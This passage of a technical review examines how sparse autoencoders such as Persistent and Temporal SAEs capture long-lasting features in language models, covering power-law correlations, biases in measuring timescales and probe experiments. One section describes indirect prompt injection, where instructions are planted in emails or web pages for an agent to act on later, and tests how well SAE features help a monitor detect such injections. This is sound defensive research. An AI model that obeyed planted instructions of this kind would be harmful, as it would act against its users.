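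The fixed network predicted new text better, with a perplexity of 59.7 against 61.4 on the Penn Treebank and 68.1 against 69.9 on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Nearly all the benefit came from less common words. On the Penn Treebank, perplexity fell by about 7 per cent for words occurring fewer than 100 times in training and hardly changed for the most common words. When Mahto and colleagues switched off groups of units, removing the slow ones did the most damage to predictions of rare words, which depend most on distant context.

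So a set of exponential memories can be useful over long distances, and ordinary training may not find the best set. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the power law, because the first layer also had fixed time constants of 3 and 4 words, and the experiment included no comparison with a different distribution with as many slow units.

### Do Persistent SAEs learn the right spread?

The same formula predicts the λ values a dictionary would need for its features, weighted equally, to produce a power law with β = 0.32. The density of rates rises steeply towards zero, so many features should have λ close to 1. The median would be 0.92, and 12 per cent of features would exceed the cap of 0.999. The Persistent SAE on Pythia-160M has a median of only 0.14, and 5 per cent of its features have λ above 0.45, compared with the 88 per cent the formula predicts.

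Some of this mismatch depends on how the curve starts. If the correlation dropped to 36 per cent at the first token and then followed the slow power law, the predicted median would also be 0.14, but 38 per cent of features would still have λ above 0.45. In either case, the learned distribution has too few slow features.

This isn't decisive, because features don't all count equally and the tool doesn't have to supply all the memory itself. The formula requires a certain total weight at each rate, and a few strong, frequently active features can supply as much weight as thousands of weak ones. Weighted by activity, the average λ is about 0.5 on Pythia and 0.65 to 0.70 on Gemma. The first version of the formula requires an average of 0.80, and the version with the steep drop requires 0.36. The weighted averages therefore don't rule out a suitable mixture. They don't confirm one either, because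 an average λ mainly describes the first few tokens, and the power law depends on the rare features at the slow end.

Reactivation matters too, because a tool whose features keep becoming active again doesn't need a slow memory to show slow correlations.

Another experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that λ would be low even if longer memories held useful information. They took a trained BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B and averaged all its features with the same fixed λ.

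| Fixed λ | Variance explained, decoder retrained | Subject probe, all features (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.87 |

With λ at 0.9, the features identified the subject of the text much better but reconstructed the hidden states much worse. Persistent SAEs are trained only for reconstruction, so training will shorten their memory even when a longer one would help to track the subject. The low λ values therefore reflect the training objective more than how long topics last. In the LSTM, by contrast, longer memories improved performance on the task the network was trained for.

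### The curse of memory

Li and colleagues use the phrase "curse of memory" for two difficulties that networks made of exponential memories have with distant inputs. The networks need many exponentials, and they take a long time to train.

For the first, they consider a target kernel that falls as τ^−(1+ω), where a smaller ω means a longer memory. The number of exponentials their method needs to approximate it within a total error ε is roughly proportional to ω × ε^(−1/ω). If ε is 0.1 and we ignore the unknown constant, that is 10 exponentials for ω = 1 and a billion for ω = 0.1.

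The figure of a billion exponentials is only an upper bound, so it doesn't rule out the mixture defence. It comes from cutting the kernel off at a distant lag and applying a general theorem, and better choices can require far fewer. Li and colleagues have not shown that so many are necessary and leave that to future work. Their estimate also includes the error over an unlimited future and covers only kernels that fall faster than 1/τ, so it doesn't apply to β = 0.32. Over 512 tokens, the five exponentials in the first table are enough.

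Exponential memories face an obstacle over unlimited distances. *State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory* (2023) describes the curse as the fact that linear recurrent networks can approximate a target only if the target's memory decays exponentially. Read literally, this contradicts Li and colleagues, who proved that such networks can approximate any kernel with a finite total weight, including some power laws. The two statements are compatible if the networks must keep their slowest decay rate above some fixed minimum, because a sum of exponentials that all decay at least that fast must eventually decay exponentially too. The Persistent SAE's cap sets such a minimum, so it is harmless at 512 tokens but not at 50,000.

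Li and colleagues' more worrying result is that training can stall when only a distant part of the target is left to learn. If that part is a separate bump at lag D, the length of the stall grows at least as fast as e^(cD)/D², where c is a constant. Their experiments also showed long plateaus in the error, including for a nonlinear network trained with Adam, the optimiser that Luo and colleagues use. But training went smoothly when the target was a simple sum of decaying exponentials.

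A power law lies between these cases, and probably closer to the easy one. It has no gap between its short-range and long-range parts. A feature whose memory is slightly too short makes errors at slightly longer lags, where the training signal is still strong, so λ can rise gradually. Luo and colleagues' results fit this view. When they lengthened the training sequences on Pythia-160M from 32 to 512 tokens, the median λ rose only from 0.12 to 0.15 and the 95th percentile from 0.39 to 0.50. If short sequences had kept features from gaining a large benefit from long memories, the slow features should have changed more.

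### Passing on slow correlations

The second defence doesn't need a mixture at all, since even a single exponential average preserves power-law correlations in its input. Call the input x and its exponential average y. Each value of y is a weighted sum of past inputs, so the product of two values of y expands into many products of inputs. Grouping these products by the distance between the inputs gives the autocovariance of y:

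$$C_y(\tau)=\sum_{m=-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\lambda^{|m|}\;C_x(\tau-m)$$

The weights on C_x add up to one, so the output's autocovariance at lag τ is an average of the input's autocovariances at nearby lags. With λ = 0.946, half the weight lies within 12 tokens of τ. A power law changes a lot between lags 4 and 16, so the averaging distorts it there, but it hardly changes between lags 244 and 268. At lag 256, with β = 0.32, the output's autocovariance differs from the input's by about 0.2 per cent.

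Averaging reduces noise, so it can make slow correlations easier to see. But if the input has no correlations beyond 50 tokens, the output will have almost none at lag 500.

This defence holds for any λ, including 0.14, regardless of how λ is distributed across the dictionary. But it relies on the encoder, because the formula describes correlations in the token-wise activations, and a feature has these only where it passes the activation threshold. If a topic leaves a weak trace that never passes the threshold, there is nothing to average. The defence also makes λ less informative, because the slow tail comes from the input and λ affects only the short lags. Two features with λ values of 0.14 and 0.946 can therefore have the same tail.

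### When an average hides its parts

A power law in averaged data may be just a mixture of exponentials. Psychologists have argued about this for decades. The share of material that people remember often seems to fall as a power of time, but most published curves are averages, and memories may fade at different rates for different people and items.

Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, showed that if each person's curve is an exponential and the rates follow a gamma distribution, the average over many people is exactly a power function of the form (1 + bt)^(−a). No other distribution of rates gives this function, but several others give a close approximation. If the rates are spread evenly from zero up to some limit, or follow half of a bell curve, the average soon approaches 1/t. In simulations with 20 time steps and no noise, a power function fitted the average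 better than an exponential once there were more than a few people.

The exponent depends on how many rates are near zero. An even spread of rates gives an exponent of 1, so an exponent of 0.32 requires more very slow curves than an even spread contains. If the slowest rate is well above zero, the average eventually becomes exponential. Averaging power functions also tends to give a different kind of curve, a power of the logarithm of time (Murre, 2023). The shape of an averaged curve is therefore an unreliable guide to the shapes of the curves that went into it.

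Luo and colleagues got their exponent of 0.32 by combining thousands of features that fade at different rates, which is how this artefact arises. But they took the median at each lag, not the mean. If every feature's persistence started at 1 and fell exponentially, the curves would never cross, so the same feature would be the median at every lag, and the median curve would be that feature's exponential. The simplest version of the artefact therefore cannot explain their result.

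A median can still mislead if the curves cross. They will cross if part of the rise along a feature's direction disappears right after the activation and the rest fades slowly. Some immediate drop is likely, because the measurement starts from tokens where the feature is active and its projection is therefore unusually high. The table gives an invented example. Features 1 and 2 barely fade. Feature 3 starts at 1 and fades with a time constant of 10 tokens. Features 4 and 5 drop immediately to 0.5 and 0.25, then fade with time constants of 80 and 800 tokens.

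| Lag | Features 1 and 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Median | Power law, β = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | above 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 16 | above 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 64 | above 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 256 | above 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 512 | above 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

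The median stays within about 13 per cent of the power law from lag 1 to lag 512, yet every feature decays exponentially after its initial drop. The median follows feature 3 at first, then feature 4 and then feature 5. An exponential memory with the right λ would suit each of these features, even though the median seems to need a different kind of memory.

A simple check is to take the geometric mean of the features' persistence curves, which means averaging their logarithms instead of the curves themselves. The logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, and the average of straight lines is also a straight line, so the geometric mean of exponentials is always an exponential, even if the curves cross. If the geometric mean still followed a power law after the first token, the features could not all be exponential. The check works only where persistence is positive, so it would have to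 leave out features that fall below their baseline. A constant offset would also bend the line, even if the decay were exponential.

When psychologists fitted each person's forgetting curve separately, a power function still fit much better than an exponential. But one person's memory for a list of words may itself be a mixture of exponentials, and the same could be true of a feature that responds to several related topics.

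## Which long-lasting features would a misfit hide or distort?

Someone who uses a Persistent SAE to look for long-lasting features will probably sort the dictionary by λ and read from the top. This can miss a feature that lasts for a whole document but has a low λ. It can also include a feature whose λ is high for some reason other than how long its subject lasts. Both errors depend on what training rewards, so a mixture of exponentials that matched a power law perfectly would not prevent them.

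### Features the model already carries forward

Memory lowers the training loss only when it supplies information that the encoder can't extract from the current hidden state. For example, a feature might be active at every token of a French document. The encoder can detect French at each token, so the feature is already correct with λ at zero. A higher λ would only make it slow to turn off when the French stops. Training should therefore push its λ down, and the feature would land in the fast half of the dictionary even if French documents run to thousands of tokens.

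Luo and colleagues added weighted past activations to an ordinary SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the error fell on 100 documents they had not used to fit the weights. The reduction gives an idea of how much a memory could still improve the reconstruction.

| Model and SAE | Error removed at lag 1 | Error removed at a longer lag |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 0.89% | 0.22% (lag 32) |
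| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka | 0.61% | 0.13% (lag 32) |
| Gemma-2-2B, both SAEs | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (lag 16) |

Activations from unrelated text made the reconstruction slightly worse, so these small gains come from the document's own context. At lag 1, between 76 and 91 per cent of features had a positive weight, depending on the model and the SAE. For the others, adding more of the same direction based on the previous activation did not improve the reconstruction.

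On Pythia, the gain is small but fades slowly, and a quarter of it remains at lag 32. A feature with the median λ of 0.14 retains practically nothing from that far back. But the lost benefit is hard to quantify because the gains at different lags overlap. A feature active 32 tokens ago was often active at the previous token too.

If training hides persistent features in this way, some features with a low λ should have long-lasting subjects. One candidate in the published list of fast features for Gemma has a λ of 0.001. According to its automatic explanation, it responds to the legal terms of software licences, which often run for hundreds of tokens. But it may respond only to a stock phrase, so this example isn't strong evidence.

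Luo and colleagues found that features with a higher λ tend to leave longer-lasting traces, but they compared the medians of large groups, which could hide a minority of features that have a low λ and leave long traces. Listing the features with λ below 0.1 that keep half of their initial rise at lag 256 would show whether such a minority exists.

A low λ may also correctly reflect that an additional memory is redundant, since Lubana and colleagues found that hidden states are strongly correlated with the recent context. The feature is still in the dictionary and active on the right tokens. Calling it fast would be a mistake, which measuring its run lengths or persistence directly would correct.

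### Rare signals can have long memories

A feature can also have a high λ because the encoder detects its subject only now and then. Suppose a topic lasts L tokens and contributes a constant amount, 1, to the hidden state. The encoder detects it on a random fraction f of those tokens, with activations of 1/f, so the average is right. If the topic is long compared with the memory, the expected squared error over one topic is approximately

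$$E(\lambda)=\frac{2\lambda^2}{1-\lambda^2}+\frac{L(1-f)}{f}\cdot\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The first term is the error from the state's slow rise and fade at the ends of the topic, and the second is the flicker that the gaps between detections cause. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best λ:

$$\frac{2\lambda}{(1-\lambda)^2}=\frac{L(1-f)}{f}$$

The table converts the solutions into time constants.

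| Length of topic | Detected on 10% of tokens | Detected on 50% | Detected on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 21 tokens (λ = 0.95) | 7.1 tokens (λ = 0.87) | 2.4 tokens (λ = 0.66) |
| 400 tokens | 42 tokens (λ = 0.98) | 14 tokens (λ = 0.93) | 4.7 tokens (λ = 0.81) |

The best time constant grows roughly with the square root of a topic's length L, so a topic that lasts four times as long gets a memory only about twice as long. The detection rate matters at least as much as length. A 100-token topic that the encoder detects on a tenth of its tokens gets a much higher λ than a 400-token topic that it detects almost everywhere, so sorting by λ would wrongly rank the shorter topic as longer-lasting.

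Real detections aren't random, and topics don't contribute a constant amount, but one of Luo and colleagues' findings still fits the simple model. They compared each part of speech's share of a feature group's activations with its share of the text. Fast features activated disproportionately on nouns, and slow ones on punctuation and conjunctions. If a topic feature is active mainly at punctuation marks, its memory has to last until the next mark. With λ at 0.918, 18 per cent of an activation's contribution remains after 20 tokens, which would be enough. Its λ would then depend on how often punctuation occurs as well as on how long topics last.

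The preference for punctuation also has a more favorable explanation. Other studies that Luo and colleagues cite suggest that language models gather information about the preceding text at punctuation marks, so a feature that is active there may draw on an unusually good summary of that text. Both explanations could be true. One could separate their effects by comparing features that are active equally often within their topics and checking whether those with longer topics still have a higher λ.

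The sparsity rule, BatchTopK, may add to the effect because it favours a few strong activations over many weak ones. A strong activation that fades slowly can represent something steady while using up only one of the allowed activations instead of dozens. A high λ could therefore partly result from the sparsity rule.

λ is still good for choosing a set of subject-related features, though using it to say that one particular feature outlasts another is riskier. As a group, the slowest features identify a text's subject nearly as well as features that Luo and colleagues selected using subject labels. When they plotted the slowest 1 per cent of Pythia's features, the five subjects formed clear clusters, which gradually blurred as they widened the selection to 80 per cent.

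A second filter, on auto-interpretation score, can undo some of the benefit. Slow features score lower than fast ones, 0.84 against 0.93 on Pythia and 0.79 against 0.89 on Gemma. The judge tries to predict activations on single tokens, which is hard when a feature's meaning emerges only from an average. A user who keeps only features with good explanations will therefore lose a larger share of the slow features than of the fast ones. The published examples all score above 0.85, so they probably make slow features look easier to interpret than they are.

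### The training window

Every training sequence starts with an empty state, even if it begins in the middle of a long discussion, and a slow feature takes time to catch up. With λ at 0.99 and a steady activation, the state is on average 85 per cent too low over a 32-token sequence, 36 per cent too low over 256 tokens and 19 per cent too low over 512. This shortfall penalises slow memories however long the topic lasts, so longer training sequences should lead to higher values of λ.

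Luo and colleagues tested five sequence lengths on Pythia-160M, from 32 to 512 tokens. The median λ rose from 0.122 at the shortest length to 0.151 at the longest, and the 95th percentile rose from 0.394 to 0.502. They conclude that the learned values are stable. This seems right for the typical feature, since the median time constant rose only from 0.48 to 0.53 tokens.

The same numbers could also reflect a slow rise that hasn't finished. At the 95th percentile, the time constant grew by 35 per cent, from 1.1 to 1.5 tokens. The empty start can't explain much of this, because a feature with λ at 0.394 loses only about 2 per cent to it in a 32-token sequence. If the signal had a single short timescale, 32-token sequences should have been long enough to learn it, and λ should have stopped rising. A gradual rise fits better with useful correlations at many timescales.

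But longer sequences also contain more tokens from late positions, and Lubana and colleagues found that the correlations between hidden states depend on position. That could raise λ slightly even if the window itself had no effect. If the rise continued at the same rate, another sixteenfold increase, to 8,192 tokens, would bring the 95th percentile to a time constant of only about 2 tokens.

The extreme end of the distribution, where the most interesting features are, remains uncertain. The reported figures stop at the 95th percentile, and 819 features lie above it. The slowest hundred could have become far slower with longer sequences without changing any of these figures. Reporting the 99th and 99.9th percentiles for each length would be an easy way to check whether they did.

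Longer sequences also wouldn't help if the training objective discourages long memories. In that case, λ would be stable across window lengths but still too low to track topics.

### What reconstruction gives up

A text's subject accounts for only part of the variation between tokens, so a memory that preserves the subject but blurs everything else scores poorly on reconstruction. That would explain why adding long averages to an already trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B helped the subject probe but made the reconstruction worse.

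Luo and colleagues also tried probes limited to a small share of the features, and a version that learned a λ for each feature afterwards. The last three columns of the table give the AUC for identifying the subject from a given share of the features. Where the averages change the reconstruction, the variance explained is measured with a decoder retrained for them.

| Memory | Order of features | Variance explained | 0.5% | 10% | 100% |
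|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Fixed, λ = 0.5 | Random | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Fixed, λ = 0.9 | Random | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Fixed, λ = 0.99 | Random | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Learned after training | Slowest first | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | Random | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE | Slowest first | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

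With all features available, an ordinary SAE with a crude average over about ten tokens scores 0.91, while the Persistent SAE scores 0.83. The ordinary SAE's activations evidently contain more information about the subject than the learned memories extract.

With only 82 features, the Persistent SAE's slowest ones score 0.79, against 0.62 for the crudely averaged SAE. But that comparison favours the Persistent SAE, because the crudely averaged SAE's features all share one λ and have no natural order, so Luo and colleagues had to pick them at random. When the Persistent SAE's features are also picked at random, they score only 0.54, so its advantage comes from having an order to select them by. It would be interesting to see how much of the gap would close if the crudely averaged SAE's features were ranked by their measured persistence.

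When Luo and colleagues fitted a separate λ for each feature after training the SAE, the ranking was nearly worthless, probably because the encoder has to be trained together with the memory. But they also fitted these later memories on much less data, making three passes through 890,000 tokens, whereas the Persistent SAE trained on about 500 million.

The test texts consist of segments of equal length, each on one subject, and the best λ depends on that length, so the 0.91 does not mean that 0.9 is the natural λ for topics. Averaging over about 100 tokens, with λ at 0.99, probably does worse because it mixes neighbouring subjects. Subject is only one kind of long-lasting content, and nobody has run the same comparison for a document's language, its narrator or the task an assistant is working on.

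### Signals that outlast the memory

A long-lasting signal in the tool's output does not necessarily mean that the tool stored something, as an experiment on prompt injection shows. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions for an AI agent into an email, web page or other document that the agent reads while working on something else. The agent may act on those instructions much later, so a monitor has to store the fact that the text was suspicious.

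Luo and colleagues used logs of a Llama 3.3 70B agent doing simulated banking, travel and office tasks. Some logs contained an injection. The researchers kept only injections that had failed, because a monitor could otherwise just detect the harmful action. They fed the logs to Gemma-2-2B and trained a linear probe to detect injections from the features at the last token of the untrusted text. They then applied the same probe, without retraining, at tokens up to 350 positions later.

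Fast features and ordinary SAEs gave the best detection at the end of the untrusted text. Further on, their accuracy fell towards chance, while the slow features kept a clearer signal. This makes the slow features useful for monitoring, whatever the cause of the difference.

The averaging alone can hardly be the cause. The highest λ among the published examples is 0.918, which leaves about one part in ten trillion of an activation's contribution after 350 tokens. For even 10 per cent to remain, λ would have to be about 0.993. Unless Gemma's dictionary contains features much slower than the published ones, the information must have reached the tool again after the injection.

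It could have done so because Gemma's hidden states still encode, hundreds of tokens later, that the context contained a suspicious instruction, or because the later text itself contains evidence of the instruction. An agent that resists an injection may mention the injection or explain why it is ignoring it, and excluding successful attacks does not remove these remarks.

Luo and colleagues suspect a mixture of slow decay and reactivation, and add that the later activations can reflect context that the hidden states already carry. If so, the Persistent SAE's contribution is to represent the old context with the same feature each time, so a probe trained at one position still works at another.

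Luo and colleagues don't report two further tests that would show where the information is. The first is to set all the persistent states to zero at the end of the untrusted text and let the tool continue. If detection still works 350 tokens later, the tool wasn't storing the signal. The second is to delete the untrusted text from the log and replay the rest. If detection still works, the injection can be detected from the later words alone.

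After each log, the researchers asked Gemma whether it contained an injection, and shifted the hidden state at the question's last token along a direction built from the probe's most important features. The direction built from slow features had the largest effect on the answer, and its effect was the most consistently positive across distances. These directions therefore influence Gemma's judgement, but this is little evidence about storage, because the intervention changes Gemma's hidden state directly and bypasses the tool's memory.

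A language model can also keep track of something without representing it at every token, because attention lets it look back at earlier positions. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied directions for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The directions were generally most active in the parts of a story that expressed or implied the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the directions represent the emotion relevant at the current token and do not by themselves track any character's emotional state. The model can recover that state by attending to earlier tokens.

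A character may stay angry for 1,000 tokens while the anger feature is active only in three short passages. An exponential memory would show three episodes of anger, each fading at a rate set by λ. A slower memory would join the episodes, but it would do the same if the character had calmed down in between. Any tool that reads only one layer's current hidden states will miss information that the model has stored at earlier positions and not yet retrieved, so this loss has little to do with the exponential shape.

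### One topic in several features

A topic can also seem short-lived because the SAE splits it among several features. Suppose five features all relate to football, and exactly one of them, chosen at random, is active at each token of a match report. Each feature is active on 20 per cent of the tokens, with an average run of 1.25 tokens. Looking at the features one at a time would suggest that the topic is short-lived, even though one of the five is active at every token.

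If this happens in practice, groups of related features should track a subject better than their members do. In the experiment with spliced documents, a feature's eight usual partners did respond more strongly to a continuing subject than the feature itself. However, this may be because the partners are more specialised. A feature for a general word like "season" fits many subjects, while its partners might be features for names of teams. Luo and colleagues show three groups of related features in Pythia, for sports, clinical studies and family. Features within a group were active near each other far more often than chance, and features from different groups rarely were.

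The removal experiments by Cagnetta and Acevedo gave a similar result, since no single feature accounted for most of the similarity between nearby hidden states. They do not show whether the rest of that similarity belongs to the same topic or to many unrelated ones.

The SAE's threshold can also break up a topic. Cagnetta and Acevedo repeated the removal with a reference token shortly after the feature had switched off. If the feature's direction had disappeared from the hidden state by then, removing it from the earlier tokens should have made almost no difference.

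| Model (on the Pile) | Reference at the run's last token | One token later | Three tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12.2% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.9% | 0.4% | about 0% |

In Pythia and Qwen, more than half of the effect remains three tokens after the feature becomes inactive in the SAE. Some of what remains may be a constant component shared by all the tokens in a text. In Gemma 2 2B, the direction disappears almost at once, so the SAE's threshold is a much smaller problem.

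A Persistent SAE helps with short gaps because its state survives them. It doesn't help if a model writes the same information along different directions at different positions, which Cagnetta and Acevedo point out is possible. The SAE would then need several features for one variable, each with its own short memory. An autocorrelation based on dot products would also miss the connection. If the features belong to a recognisable group, summing them before measuring how long they last would repair the split. Otherwise, repairing it requires comparing all pairs of directions, which is a much larger calculation.

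### Timescales measured from short texts

Measuring each feature's timescale directly from its autocorrelation is the obvious remedy for a misleading λ, but neuroscientists who do this for brain activity have found that the usual method is biased. In *A Flexible Bayesian Framework for Unbiased Estimation of Timescales*, Zeraati, Engel and Levina (2022) simulated signals with known timescales and fitted exponentials to their autocorrelations. The fitted timescales were consistently too short, even with the correct formula and recordings 50 times as long as the true timescale.

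The main cause is subtracting the average. In a short recording, a slow signal may stay above its long-run average the whole time. The recording's own average is then too high, and subtracting it removes part of the slow signal along with the baseline. I made a rough calculation for text, using the correlation at lag 20 in 200-token samples to estimate time constants. A feature with a true time constant of 20 tokens would seem to have one of about 14, and a feature with a true time constant of 100 tokens would seem to have one of about 37, so a fivefold difference would shrink to less than threefold.

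Because the bias depends on length, Zeraati and colleagues warn against comparing timescales from recordings of different durations. The same warning should apply to comparing features measured on short web pages with features measured on long books. The bias becomes negligible when recordings are long enough. *Brain-wide organization of intrinsic timescales at single-neuron resolution* therefore uses direct fits, with ten-minute recordings and lags of up to five seconds. Keeping the same ratio of length to maximum lag for lags of up to 512 tokens would require documents of about 61,000 tokens.

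If many short recordings share the same average, one can compute it from all of them together. *MR. Estimator, a toolbox to determine intrinsic timescales from subsampled spiking activity* (2020) demonstrates this on 50 simulated trials. Using a separate average for each trial distorted the correlations, while a common average gave the correct ones even for very short trials. But Zeraati and colleagues add that if the true average varies between trials, using a common one produces false slow timescales.

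Subtracting a common average from all text samples makes stable differences between documents count as persistence, while subtracting each sample's own average removes anything that lasts throughout that sample. A shift in the average between trials of a brain recording is often a nuisance, such as a change in the animal's alertness, but in text the shift may be the topic, which a slow feature should capture.

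Zeraati and colleagues propose simulating the bias instead of trying to avoid it. They generate artificial signals with chosen timescales and the same length as the real recordings, compute autocorrelations for both in the same way, and keep the timescales that give the best match. When they applied this to activity in a monkey's visual cortex, two timescales described the data better than one. Their estimates were 8 and 70 milliseconds, while a direct fit gave 5 and 57. A model with only one timescale gave 58.

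The single value describes neither process. The same thing could happen to an SAE feature that responds briefly to a word and also follows a topic, because training has to fit one λ to both. The feature might then look moderately slow, although nothing in the text has a moderate timescale.

The λ values in a Persistent SAE don't come from fitting autocorrelations, so the bias matters only when someone checks them against measured timescales. Simulation could make those checks fairer, but it still requires choosing a model. Zeraati and colleagues define a timescale by an exponential rate of decay, and they note that there is no generally accepted definition for many signals that don't decay this way. If a feature's correlations follow a power law, the feature has no single duration in tokens, and the measured duration will depend on the range of lags used.

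## Do temporal tools without an exponential memory avoid the problem?

Temporal tools without an exponential memory avoid the exponential shape, but they lack other useful properties. The Temporal SAE has no memory and instead trains some of its features to change slowly. Temporal Feature Analysis can weight the past in any pattern, but it doesn't carry the past forward as a short list of features. Neither tool produces a number like λ that ranks features by how long they last.

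### Training neighbouring tokens to match

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that meaning changes slowly along a text while grammar changes from word to word. They reserve 20 per cent of the dictionary for high-level features and the rest for low-level ones. They train the high-level features to reconstruct the hidden state as well as possible on their own, and the low-level features to reconstruct what is left.

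A further term in the loss acts only on the high-level features. In a batch of N pairs of neighbouring tokens, pair i contributes

$$-\log\frac{\exp s\left(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(i)}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\left(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(j)}\right)}$$

and a mirror-image term. Here z is the list of high-level activations, and s is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The loss is low when a token resembles its own neighbour more than it resembles tokens from the other pairs, most of which come from other texts. With three pairs, the loss is 0.55 if neighbours match perfectly and different pairs share nothing. It is 1.10 if all tokens have identical features, so training can't succeed by making the features constant.

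On Gemma-2-2B, the Temporal SAE explained 75 per cent of the variance, against 75 and 76 per cent for the Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs. Probes on its features were better at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, with little or no loss in identifying parts of speech. Bhalla and colleagues also steered the model's text by adding features' directions to the hidden states. Across 30 features, the Temporal SAE's high-level ones changed the text's content with less damage to its coherence than other SAEs' features did.

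The contrastive loss takes up capacity. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the loss to video, describes the weight on the contrastive term as controlling a tradeoff between accurate reconstruction and features suited to a task.

### What lag one says about lag 500

A constraint on neighbouring tokens guarantees very little about distant ones. If the high-level features at neighbouring tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.99, they are about 8 degrees apart. Eleven such steps in the same direction add up to nearly 90 degrees, so features eleven tokens apart can have a similarity of about zero.

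The same 0.99 is also compatible with very slow decay. If an exponential and a power law of the form (τ + 1)^(−β) both equal 0.99 at lag 1, the exponential falls to 0.006 by lag 512, while the power law falls only to 0.91. The contrastive loss can't distinguish them because it never compares tokens more than one step apart.

It does favour long-lasting features indirectly. Most of the other pairs come from other texts, so a feature for the document's subject helps to recognise a token's neighbour, but so does a feature for the current sentence. How long the features last therefore depends on the hidden states, and a tool without a memory can follow a power law if the hidden states do. When Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts, some features stayed active after the subject had changed. The tool stores nothing between tokens, so this carry-over must come from the language model.

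They also tried pairing each token with a random earlier one. They describe the method as choosing from all earlier tokens, but the experiment as choosing only from those within 25 tokens. The table shows how this and other changes affected probes on Pythia-160M that could use only five features.

| Change to the Temporal SAE | Subject | Which question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair with a random earlier token | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
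| Make half the dictionary high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Make a tenth of it high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Reward similarity without contrasting pairs | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

Longer lags helped the probe identify the particular question but not its subject. Enlarging the high-level group had almost the same effect, so the gain may not be specific to longer lags. Even if it is, a lag of 25 tokens is well short of the range where an exponential and a power law differ most.

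### Later tests of the Temporal SAE

Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs and found no clear difference in empirical persistence between the high-level and low-level features. This would be expected if smoothness at lag 1 does little to predict persistence at longer lags. However, their Pythia version may not be a faithful copy. Its high-level features made larger jumps between tokens than its low-level ones (0.18 against 0.11), whereas Bhalla and colleagues reported the reverse (0.09 against 0.17). On Gemma, the two teams' results agree.

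In the sequence of four sentences on different subjects, the Temporal SAE's high-level features were 0.14 more similar within a sentence than between sentences. Luo and colleagues compare this with a gap of 0.57 for their slow features' states, but averaging inflates that figure. The fairer comparison is with the same slow features before averaging. Their gap was 0.03, so the Temporal SAE did better on that one sequence.

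Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tested the Temporal SAE on a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. The task was to match a passage to another from the same document, among 749 candidates, when the two had few words in common. The right passage ranked in the top five 64.1 per cent of the time, the best result for any SAE that encodes single tokens. But a judge model found a stable concept, rather than a fixed phrase or a formatting pattern, in only 16.8 per cent of the Temporal SAE's features, compared with 17.2 per cent for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The judged features were sampled from the whole dictionary, so the high-level fifth may have scored better than this average.

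In another test, researchers looked for a feature that detects backtracking, which means abandoning one plan for another partway through a line of reasoning. After they removed cue words such as "wait", the Temporal SAE's feature detected fewer than 5 per cent of the passages, so smooth features can evidently still depend on individual words.

### Averaging whole passages

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) object to rewarding smoothness at all. They point out that features for concepts often activate at scattered positions in a text. Such a feature can represent something long-lasting and still score badly on a test of smoothness across neighbouring tokens.

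Der and colleagues instead average the hidden states over a whole turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the average. In one example, an assistant wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the ordinary SAE's features covered digits and arithmetic but none represented the mistake. They picked their examples by hand to show this contrast, so the examples illustrate the idea but don't show how often it works.

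A plain average over a passage weights every token in it equally and ignores everything outside it. It has no exponential tail, but someone has to choose the passage, and averaging removes all detail about position. When Der and colleagues used turn-averaged features to reconstruct single tokens, the error was 1.8 times that of guessing zero every time.

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE to predict the average hidden state of the next or previous passage. Their passages were 32 to 512 tokens long, so the centres of two neighbours were also 32 to 512 tokens apart. This trains features directly on long lags, which the Temporal SAE does not. The SAE found the matching passage 77.0 per cent of the time. The language model processed the two passages separately, so this result could not come from context carried forward by the model. Even so, a dense network given one passage's average explained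 68 per cent of the variance in its neighbour's, so much of what an average hidden state contains is evidently shared across a document.

### The assumption of independence

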